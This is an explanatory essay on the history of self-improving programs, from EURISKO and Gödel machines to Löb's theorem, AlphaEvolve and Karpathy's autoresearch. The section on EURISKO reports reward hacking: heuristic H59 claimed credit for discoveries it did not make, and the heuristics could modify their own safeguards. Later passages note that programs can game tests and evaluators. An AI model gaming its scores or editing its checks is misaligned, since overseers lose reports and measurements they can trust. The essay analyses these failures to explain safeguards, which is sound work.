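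EURISKO's best-known success was in the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of the war game Traveller, where players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 parameters, so there were far too many combinations to try. The rules filled more than 100 pages. Lenat, who had never played the game, entered 146 concepts by hand to describe it.

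EURISKO started with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. It varied the design, simulated a battle between the new fleet and the old, and listed the differences that might explain the result. It turned these into possible design rules, checked them against earlier battles, and built new fleets to test the rules that passed. The successful rules then guided the next variations. The whole process took about 10,000 simulated battles and 1,300 hours of computing.

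The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed five of the enemy's 20. After four exchanges EURISKO had 46 ships left and its opponent had one. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat outlasted the rest of a losing fleet. Lenat won the 1981 tournament with this fleet, and several opponents resigned after one or two exchanges.

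The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, Lenat told Johnson, announced the final version only a week or so before the event. Many of EURISKO's designs were now illegal, but some of its general rules of thumb still applied. One was to choose solutions that were nearly extreme. Lenat won again with a fleet made up mostly of fast, unarmoured ships. The organisers then told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

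The second win is the better evidence that EURISKO had learned something reusable, but it had mostly learned to exploit the game's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat accepted that this taught little about real naval design.

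It is also hard to say how much of the work was EURISKO's. Every morning, after the program had run overnight, Lenat deleted rules he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. But he reports no comparison in which he pruned random designs without the program's rules, so the 40% is only his impression.

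### The rule that took credit

EURISKO gave each heuristic a "worth" of up to 1,000, which rose when the heuristic contributed to valuable discoveries. One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. When Lenat examined H59, he could not at first see what was so good about it.

This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. As noted earlier, a loop whose evaluator is an ordinary file faces the same danger. Lenat found reward hacking hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. In the end he put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

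Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, argues that EURISKO and later evolutionary methods had the same limit because people had fixed their evaluators in advance. This reasonably explains why such systems stayed within the tasks people gave them. But H59 got its score because the evaluator was too open to change, and opening up more of it would have made this problem worse.

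### Lenat's diagnosis

There is no record of EURISKO coming to a halt as AM did. In 1983 Lenat was still optimistic about it, especially for designing three-dimensional computer chips. But by late 1984 he had moved on to another project, and in 1989 he explained why programs like EURISKO don't keep going until they become generally intelligent.

Lenat (1989) argued in *When Will Machines Learn?* that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows little learns slowly. He estimated that EURISKO knew about ten thousand things and a six-year-old child about a billion. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had made a similar case in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), writing that a learning program must start with a significant body of knowledge. EURISKO's history supports this point. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg note on the Alignment Forum that someone had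 to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for every field it worked in.

Lenat's new project, Cyc, was an attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand. It had about half a million entries in 1989, and he expected the number to grow a hundredfold by the end of 1994. He thought Cyc could start learning mostly on its own at roughly that point, but it did not. This is evidence against entering facts by hand as a remedy, but not against the diagnosis, since a program could acquire broad knowledge in another way.

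Other researchers disagreed about how well anyone understood these programs. In a Usenet post, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because no follow-up studies had established why it succeeded and failed. Haase thought Lenat's attempts to explain AM were unusual in a field where researchers normally abandoned their programs after a few impressive examples. Both have a point, because Lenat wrote a great deal about his programs but few other people tested his explanations. Testing them may now be easier, because *Found*, a post on a retrocomputing forum, reports that the source code of AM, and apparently of EURISKO, has turned up in public archives.

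### Why random edits rarely help

A program without knowledge can try to improve as evolution does, by making random changes and keeping the ones that work. Lenat tried this in a simulation of competing animals, which hardly improved with random mutations. They improved quickly once heuristics linked useful changes, so that one offspring might have thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears together. Lenat gives no figures, but the simulation directly compared blind and informed changes.

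Programs are even harder to improve through small changes than simulated animals are. Lenat observed that most small changes to a program have either no effect or an enormous, usually catastrophic one. Good changes also tend to have several parts. Suppose a program looks for a name in an alphabetical list by reading from the top. It would be much faster to look in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. This requires a lower limit, an upper limit, a midpoint and a rule for moving the limits. With only some of these in place, the program is no faster and may give wrong answers, so selection doesn't favor the half-finished versions.

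If a program allows, say, 10,000 possible edits and an improvement needs four particular ones, in any order, a random set of four succeeds about once in 400 trillion attempts. At one test per second, that many attempts would take about 13 million years. Real programs can often be improved in more than one way, which shortens the wait, but random search would be practical only if there were a great many ways.

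Genetic programming, which John Koza popularized in the early 1990s, improves the odds of producing a working program. It represents programs as trees and creates new ones by swapping whole branches between successful parents, so the offspring always obey the grammar of the language. Koza and colleagues used it to evolve electronic circuits, some of which matched patented designs. But in the 1990s Peter Nordin, Frank Francone and Wolfgang Banzhaf found that many of these swaps made the offspring worse. The evolved programs also tended to fill up with code that did nothing, and the procedure for finding improvements stays the same, as it does in a genetic algorithm.

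Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a way round this last limit in his 1987 diploma thesis in Munich. Some programs would solve tasks, others would modify those programs, and evolution would favour the modifiers whose offspring did well. Further programs could modify the modifiers, and so on.

Programs that modify other programs take a long time to judge, and each higher level takes much longer. Suppose testing a program that solves a task takes one second, and judging any modifier requires testing 100 of the programs it produces. Testing one modifier then takes 100 seconds, testing a modifier of modifiers takes 10,000 seconds, and a single test one level higher takes more than 11 days. EURISKO ran into the same problem. It separated heuristics that could work on other heuristics from those that could not, partly because running a heuristic on another heuristic took much longer. Lenat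 would have preferred not to separate them, but he explained that testing one new rule might mean creating and testing a dozen ordinary concepts.

### Was the loop easy to write?

Programmers sometimes say that anyone could have written a self-improving program in the 1970s. In modern notation, the core of one is short:

```
best = first_improver
while time_left():
    new = best(best)
    if score(new) > score(best):
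        best = new
```

Here the current improver takes its own code as input and returns a changed version. The score measures how well an improver improves a set of programs, which can include the improver itself. A competent Lisp programmer of the time could have written this, but the difficulty lies in what the functions have to do.

A self-improving program needs a score that rewards improvements that matter outside the test. EURISKO did best at Traveller and chip design, where Lenat could simulate the results and there was plenty left to discover. But a simulation limits what a program can find. Lenat wrote that a program given a simulator of Newtonian physics might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's. Similarly, a program scored on a few small programming tasks could become very good at those tasks and nothing else.

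Computing power was also scarce. EURISKO needed the equivalent of 54 days on a Xerox workstation for one game, and ten times as long for its work on chips. Faster machines would have helped with testing, but they could not have made random editing practical. In the example above, an improvement that needs five particular edits takes 2,000 times as many attempts as one that needs four, so a computer 2,000 times faster could find improvements only one edit longer in the same time.

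Self-improving programs therefore lacked, above all, a source of informed changes. Lenat wrote by hand the heuristics that suggested changes, one field at a time, and no program could generate informed changes across fields until language models could propose several coordinated edits at once.

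## Can a program prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

A program can prove that some changes to itself are improvements if someone has defined "improvement" exactly and a proof is short enough to find. EURISKO kept whatever scored highly, including rules like H59 that had done nothing to deserve their scores. In *Gödel Machines* (2003; published as a book chapter in 2007), Schmidhuber proposed a program that would keep only the changes it could prove useful.

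### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. A problem solver interacts with the outside world and can start as any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. The rewrite may replace any of the code, including the proof searcher.

Proofs start from axioms, which the machine takes as given. They describe:

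- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's own initial code
- the cost of each instruction and the inputs that count as rewards
- the environment, usually as a set of probability distributions that might govern the inputs
- the utility function, typically the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life
- the usual rules of arithmetic, logic and probability.

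Including the machine's own code causes no regress, for the same reason that a program can print itself.

The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Such a program can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's current memory. Every proof is therefore valid, and the machine only has to check whether the last line has the right form. Schmidhuber calls this last line the target theorem:

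*expected utility if the rewrite runs at time t > expected utility if it does not*

If the machine does not run the rewrite, it continues as before and keeps searching for other rewrites. If waiting would be better because a much better rewrite would soon turn up, the right-hand side is larger, so the inequality is false and the machine cannot prove it from true axioms. The first rewrite it accepts is therefore better than waiting for any other that the searcher would have found. Schmidhuber calls this "globally optimal", but it is optimal only relative to the axioms and the original searcher. A better program may exist that the searcher would never have found.

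The target theorem also accounts for later rewrites, because utility is measured over the rest of the machine's life. Schmidhuber's 1987 design needed modifiers of modifiers, and each level was far slower to test than the last. In this design, a single proof covers all the levels. The machine can change its utility function too, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one.

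### One rewrite from proposal to proof

Schmidhuber's example of an easy rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Suppose the subroutine takes 1,000 steps per run.

1. A proof-writing program reads the machine's code and writes a patch containing a 500-step version.
2. It proves from the hardware axioms that the two versions return the same result for every input that fits in memory.
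3. It proves that installing the patch takes 20,000 steps, so the patch pays for itself after 40 runs.
4. It proves that the subroutine will run at least a million more times, which means the patch will free almost 500 million steps.
5. It proves that having these extra steps raises expected utility. This gives the target theorem for some time t in the near future.
6. The machine checks that t has not already passed, waits for it, and runs the patch.

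The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one. Steps 2 to 4 are ordinary program analysis. Step 5 is harder than it looks, because extra computing steps help only if the machine uses them well, and it may use them to find and accept further rewrites.

### Why nobody has a useful one

The first difficulty is finding a proof. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length. With ten possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one of every 10²⁰ steps. At a billion steps a second, the searcher would need more than 3,000 years to run each step of that program. Schmidhuber proves that as problems get harder, the search time grows no faster than the time the best proof-writing program needs, but this result ignores constant factors like the one above. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher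 to remove the delay, but it would have to find its first proof with the slow version. He ends by asking which useful theorems people should supply at the start.

Proofs about the outside world also depend on assumptions about it. Schmidhuber answers that the axioms can include probabilities, so the machine can prove things about expected reward without predicting events exactly. He is right, but such a proof is only as reliable as the probabilities someone put in.

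Even without uncertainty, proving that a change is an improvement may take as many steps as testing it. A finite calculation can settle whether a new training method gives a network a lower error on a fixed set of data, but it involves an enormous number of operations, and nobody knows a general way to prove the result that is shorter than carrying out the calculation. Schmidhuber allowed for this by letting the machine record the contents of its memory as a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does.

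There is also a limit on what any method can decide. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Being a better problem solver is a property of this kind:

1. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a new solver gets more questions right than the current one.
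2. Take any program P. Write a solver that first runs P, ignores its output, and then answers one more question correctly than the current solver does.
3. If P eventually stops, the new solver is better. If P never stops, the new solver never answers anything.
4. The checker would therefore decide whether P stops, which Turing showed that no program can do for every P.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove a similar result for programs that simulate and modify themselves in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Schmidhuber replies that his machine can ignore any rewrite it cannot settle, and that a machine with a limited lifetime deals with only a limited number of events. Both replies are sound. If a solver must answer within an hour, for example, the trick with P no longer works, because we can wait an hour. Rice's theorem rules out a program that can correctly judge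 every change, but it doesn't rule out proofs that particular changes are improvements.

People constantly try out changes and adopt them without being able to prove them useful. Schmidhuber therefore goes too far when he argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either.

### Löb's theorem

The difficulty with step 5 comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, and it would remain even if proofs were easy to find. Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and let A be any sentence. If T proves "if T proves A, then A is true", then T proves A.

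T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when it can already prove A, even though the sentence seems only to express confidence in T. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains the theorem as a limit on when a proof system can trust itself. The proof uses a relative of Gödel's sentence. Assume that T proves "if T proves A, then A".

1. Gödel's method gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A".
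2. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then A". T also proves "T proves L", because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting these together, T proves A.
3. T can itself carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves A". Combined with our assumption, this gives "if T proves L, then A".
4. The last sentence is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L. By step 2, T proves A.

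If A is the false sentence 0 = 1, trusting T about A means believing that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied Löb's theorem to programs that build their own successors. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, giving a repeating pattern. Suppose a machine M1 will switch on a successor M2 only after proving in the formal theory T that whatever M2 does will be safe. M2, likewise, acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe.

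1. By reading M2's code, M1 proves "M2 takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe".
2. M1 needs to reach the conclusion "every action M2 takes is safe".
3. To get there, it needs "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe" for every action M2 might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular action only if it also proves that the action is safe.
5. M1 would therefore have to prove in advance that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones that M2's check is there to prevent.

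So M1 cannot approve M2 this way, even though M2 is exactly as careful as M1. M1 could still approve M2 by working out everything M2 would do, but then it would gain little from a successor that can find new proofs.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argue in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that Gödel machines have the same problem. A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on. But it can't prove that its current proof system is consistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything. The machine therefore can't rule out that carrying on might lead it to accept an extremely good rewrite because of a nonsensical proof, so it can't show that the rewrite on offer is better.

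This undermines the easy example but probably doesn't block every rewrite. If the goal rewards only speed, a machine might prove that the new code would do exactly what the old code would have done, but sooner. The machine wouldn't have to trust either program to prove this, because the proof just compares them.

### Ways round it, and what they cost

Simply adding an axiom that T is trustworthy makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use a story they call the procrastination paradox to show why this is more than a technicality. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Either way someone presses the button, so waiting is fine. The agent reasons the same way at every moment and never presses it.

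A safer method uses a sequence of formal systems. T0 is the standard axioms of set theory, T1 adds the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, but after seven rewrites no weaker system is left in the sequence. Starting with a higher system allows more rewrites, but they still run out eventually.

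Fallenstein found an infinite descending sequence of systems in which each can trust the next, so there is no limit on the number of rewrites. This trust covers only claims that a checkable condition holds at every time t, such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". It does not cover claims that something will eventually happen, such as the button being pressed.

Other proposals restrict the successor or change the rules of reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which in practice could mean preventing a machine from rewriting certain parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Any such logic must drop or weaken something that the proof of Löb's theorem uses, such as the rule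 that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling agents on the Alignment Forum, would rather assume a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm and let everything below it become very capable. This avoids much of the difficulty, but the meta level itself never improves.

Using probabilities instead of proofs does not automatically help. Paul Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2013, and Fallenstein later showed that their system suffers from almost the same procrastination paradox. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, however, suggests it is plausible that a reasoner could trust itself if it used heuristic arguments, whose conclusions can change when new arguments appear. The reasoner's conclusions could then be wrong.

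### Tests instead of proofs

Today's self-improving agents avoid Löb's obstacle because they don't require proofs. Zhang and colleagues find that practical systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on benchmarks or statistical estimates instead. This makes self-improvement practical but loses several things that a proof would provide.

A test covers only the cases someone runs. The search method described earlier, which looks in the middle of an alphabetical list and discards half, is a famous example. The version in the Java programming language contained a mistake for about nine years before its author, Joshua Bloch, publicised it in 2006. It calculated the midpoint by adding the lower and upper limits and halving the sum, but in lists of more than about a billion entries, which ordinary tests never used, the sum could be too large for the computer's number format. A proof covers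 every case only if its axioms describe the real machine. Jon Bentley had proved a textbook version of the search correct even though it contained the same mistake, because his proof assumed that numbers could be as large as necessary.

Test results are also noisy. Suppose an agent solves half of all problems of some type, and we try 100 changes that have no effect. For each change, we test the old and new versions on 100 random problems apiece and accept the change if the new version scores higher by a large enough margin.

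| Lead required | Worthless changes that pass, out of 100 | Chance that at least one passes | Chance that a real gain of 10 points passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 problem | 47 | almost 100% | 91% |
| 12 problems | 5 | over 99% | 42% |
| 24 problems | fewer than 1 | 4% | 3% |

A stricter threshold keeps out worthless changes but also rejects nearly all the good ones. To keep the chance of any mistake below 5% and still detect a 10-point gain four times out of five, we would need about 850 problems per version. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 85,000.

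Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured this effect in agents that edited their own harnesses over 30 rounds. When the agents kept any change that raised the validation score, 45.59% of the accepted changes did not improve performance on separate test questions. A statistical rule reduced this to 2.78%. The mistaken acceptances were partly due to noise and partly due to reusing the same validation questions, since later changes could suit those questions in particular.

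The mistakes did less harm than one might expect from the percentages. Averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, scores still rose by 23.6 percentage points under the careless rule, compared with 24.8 under the careful one. The careful rule also rejected most of the real improvements. The test set had only 300 questions, so some of the changes counted as mistakes may have been small improvements.

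*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets the stricter goal of limiting the chance of ever accepting a change that does not help. Its method divides a total error allowance among all future tests. With an allowance of 5%, the first test might get 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many tests follow. Later improvements therefore need much stronger evidence. In one of the paper's calculations, a modest real gain had a 29% chance of being accepted if its test got the full 5%, but under 5% with the tenth test's share.

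They also simulated 2,000 runs of a program choosing settings for numerical calculations. When each change got only a quick test, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. None did with the stricter method, but it took 8.9 times as many comparisons and raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%. When they demanded more accurate calculations, the quick test made no mistakes, so the extra comparisons were unnecessary. Careful testing is therefore worthwhile only where bad changes are common or hard to undo.

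Even a perfect statistical result is weaker than Schmidhuber's target theorem, because it covers only the average score on a stated set of tasks, not all of a change's consequences. It also holds only while the evaluator stays the same, so Wu and colleagues prevented the agent from changing the evaluator, as Lenat eventually prevented EURISKO from changing part of itself.

A program can also game tests, and although it can't game a proof in the same way, the definition of utility used in the proof can still be wrong. Schmidhuber notes that if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, his machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, after proving that the deletion is an improvement under that definition.

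### Where proof works again

Proof has become practical for software whose correct behaviour people can specify exactly. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The code was under 10,000 lines, but the proof took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write many such proofs, which removes much of the labour, and they are a far better source of proofs than Schmidhuber's blind search. Nobody has to trust the model, because a small checking program verifies each step.

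An agent could use this method for rewrites like the faster subroutine, where the specification only requires the new code to return the same results as the old. It could also prove that a new harness never writes to the files containing its tests. But neither proof would show that the agent had become a better AI researcher, because nobody has written a specification for that.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) gives two reasons why such a specification is hard to write. Sometimes we know what success would be but have to wait years to observe it, as with a new drug. Other times, the value of an idea depends on questions that nobody can ask until the idea exists. The concepts of entropy and the gene, for example, became important without raising a score that scientists were already using. Cao and Yang call this the "verifier gap".

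Their argument applies best to new concepts. Much AI research has a simpler goal, such as training an equally good model with half the compute, and experiments can measure that. But an agent that scores better on a set of research tasks isn't necessarily better at improving other agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent produced by their AIDE² system was better at this than the one people had built, but the results were too noisy to tell.

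## How do language models make an automated research loop work?

Much of AI research consists of changing a program, running it and measuring whether it got better. EURISKO worked this way, but Lenat had to hand-write the rules for suggesting changes. A language model can suggest sensible changes to almost any program, and since 2023 this has made an old kind of search a practical research tool.

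The cycle is short enough to write out:

```
best = starting_program
best_score = score(run(best))
log = []
while time_left():
    change = model.propose(best, log)
    trial = apply(change, best)
    result = run(trial)
    if score(result) > best_score:
        best, best_score = trial, score(result)
    log.append((change, result))
```

In each round, the model reads the best program so far and a log of earlier attempts, then proposes a change. Ordinary code applies the change, runs the new program, scores the result and logs the attempt. If the score has gone up, the new program replaces the old one. Otherwise the loop discards it. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so it can use information from earlier rounds only if that information is in the text it reads.

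### What a language model adds

Older evolutionary programs ran the same cycle with random edits, or with editing rules that people wrote for each field. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on the Google DeepMind system of that name, points out that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of the field. A language model has learned from a great deal of public code and from papers about it. For example, it can write all four parts of the fast search through an alphabetical list at once because it has seen the method many times.

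The white paper illustrates this with a program that trains a network to classify images. The language model receives the current program, an earlier one and the scores of both. Its output identifies the network as too small and proposes two changes together: doubling the number of main building blocks from three to six, and adding a penalty on large weights. A larger network memorises its training images more easily, and the penalty counteracts this.

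Language models can also read error messages. If a random edit makes a program crash, an evolutionary search usually gets only a bad score. A model that reads "out of memory" can try a smaller network next time.

Finally, a language model handles ideas, code and results as text. A researcher can paste a paper into the prompt, and the model can turn a sentence from it into code and describe the outcome. EURISKO, by contrast, could work only on heuristics written in a special format.

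### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, was the first of these systems to attract wide attention. One problem it worked on was to choose as many points as possible from a grid so that no three lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. FunSearch evolved a short function that ranked the points, and a fixed program went through them in that order, adding each point that didn't form a line with two already chosen. In eight dimensions this produced a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record.

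FunSearch could evolve only one function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of suggestions from a small language model. Its successor AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, evolves files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of suggestions. The Tokyo company Sakana AI reports that its system ShinkaEvolve solved some optimisation problems with 150 suggestions. The problems differ, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much more efficient the search has become.

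AlphaEvolve stores a population of programs with their scores, whereas the simple loop above keeps only the best one. It picks one program to modify and shows the model several others for inspiration. The database keeps good programs of different kinds because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that leads to a better program than the current best, and a search that discarded it could get stuck.

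The user supplies the evaluator, a function that takes a program and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve runs quick, easy tests on new programs first, and only those that pass go on to tests that need more computing. This makes it practical to use around 100 hours of computing on a promising candidate. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the results on the one measure they cared about. They suggest that programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied ideas.

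Removing parts of the system one at a time showed which ones mattered. The test problem was to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. The results got worse when the system used only a small model, when the prompt left out background information, and when the model got the same starting program every time. The model did better when it could build on its earlier attempts, so a capable model alone was not enough.

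AlphaEvolve's best-known result came from the same problem. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. The method also works on larger matrices, because each entry of a 4 × 4 grid can itself be a matrix, and each multiplication saved is then a multiplication of two whole matrices. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a standard search program, and the improved program found the 48-multiplication method. AlphaEvolve can therefore improve a program that searches for better methods, but it does not change itself in the process.

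On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems behind the new results and advised on how to set them up. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months on this kind of setup, discovering unstated constraints and working out which scores would guide the system to valid solutions.

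### Data centres and Gemini training

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a formula that gives each available machine a score:

*score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)*

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use similar shares of both.

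Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 16 processors and 20 gigabytes free, which gives c = 0.25, m = 0.8 and a score of about −4.6. The job goes to machine A. On machine B it would leave 12 processors free but only 4 gigabytes of memory for them to use.

Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it everywhere. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read and debug it.

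AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it uses. It found a better way to divide large matrices into smaller blocks for multiplication, which made an important kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on specialised chips) 23% faster on average. This reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

The difference arises because training includes much work that the kernel does not affect. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 81% as long (1/1.23), which saves 19% of its running time. If this cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the total, since 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. Even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. It also applies to research, where a loop that speeds up one step soon leaves the other steps as the main source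 of delay.

Gemini did help to improve its own training here, but a 1% saving makes the next improvement only slightly easier to find. Novikov and colleagues wrote that the gains were moderate and that feedback to the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. The saving in engineers' time may have mattered more. The white paper reports that work on the kernel went from several months to days, although the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it went from weeks to days.

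AlphaEvolve's role at Google has since grown. In 2025 it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but other design software independently caught the same problem. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to design the next generation of chips. It had also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, doing in two days what had taken people months.

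### Autoresearch: 700 experiments on a small model

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop in March 2026. In Karpathy (2026), *autoresearch*, an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single chip. The project has three important files:

- `prepare.py` prepares the data and scores the model. Nobody edits it.
- `train.py` defines the network and how it learns. The agent may change anything in it.
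- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English. The human researcher edits it.

The agent changes `train.py`, trains a model for exactly five minutes and checks the score, which is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode text it has not trained on. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs. The agent keeps the change if the score falls and otherwise undoes it. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, so a researcher can start it in the evening and have around 100 results by morning.

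The time limit makes very different changes comparable. A bigger network can learn more from each piece of text but gets through less text in five minutes, so it does better only if the extra learning outweighs the lost text. The limit also leads the agent to the best model for the chip it is running on. The drawback, as Karpathy notes, is that people with different hardware can't compare their results.

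Karpathy let autoresearch run for about two days on nanochat, his own small language model project, which he had already tuned by hand. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or one for every 35 experiments. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post about the run, adds that the improvements worked in combination and carried over from a 12-layer network to a 24-layer one.

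With all 20 changes, the larger model's "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines this as the time a machine with eight H100 chips needs to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a set of 22 tests. The original GPT-2 took a week to train on 32 older chips. The changes cut the time by 10.9%, which is a 12% increase in training speed. If they had contributed equally, each would have made training about 0.6% faster.

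Gains this small are hard to tell from chance, and an agent that tries 700 changes will get some lucky results. Testing the changes on a larger model with a different measure of success is a useful check. It shows that the 20 changes help when combined, but not that each one does. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, classes both autoresearch and AlphaEvolve's faster kernels as anecdotes about what agents have contributed. The improvements are real, but they don't show how much AI research as a whole has sped up.

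### Is it only tuning?

Most neural networks have settings that people choose in advance, such as the number of layers and how far each training step moves the weights. Software for tuning them existed long before language models. A Hacker News commenter asked Karpathy what autoresearch had done that such software could not. Karpathy pointed to a second round, which cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He had told the agent to look for ideas in another project, modded-nanogpt. The agent tuned settings and also changed the network's design, and some of the design changes helped. An ordinary tuner can't read another project and borrow from it, but people had already come up with the ideas the agent borrowed.

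*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared classical tuners with LLM agents on Karpathy's task. The tuners could adjust 14 settings, while the agents could rewrite the training code. Every method had 24 hours of training time and three separate runs.

| Method | Average best score (bits per byte, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's original settings | 0.991 |
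| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard tuner | 0.9768 |
| Tuner combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agents fell short of the best tuners. But the gap for the agent with Opus was only 0.0002, and the results of individual runs typically varied by ten times as much, so the two were about equal. A system that combined a tuner with a language model did best. The tuner kept track of which settings had worked, and the language model could overrule its suggestion in 30% of trials.

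The experiment also tested whether models learn from failures. Two methods that used the mid-sized model to choose settings ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random guessing (56%), even though the model had the full record of earlier crashes. The code-editing agents crashed much less often, and stronger models reduced the rate further, from 19% of trials with the smallest model to 5% with Opus. These models are now several generations old, so the comparison with tuners may have changed.

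*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined every edit in 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's overall structure were rarer but more likely to raise its score. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and had an ordinary tuner adjust their numerical settings, using only 24 tests per program. In 13 of the 15 cases compared, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. The language models had apparently found the useful structures early, then spent much of the run on adjustments that a tuner could have made more efficiently.

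The systems also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted from earlier versions of the same program. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what it has already deleted. Even a loop that records every attempt can waste time if the model doesn't see the relevant part of the record.

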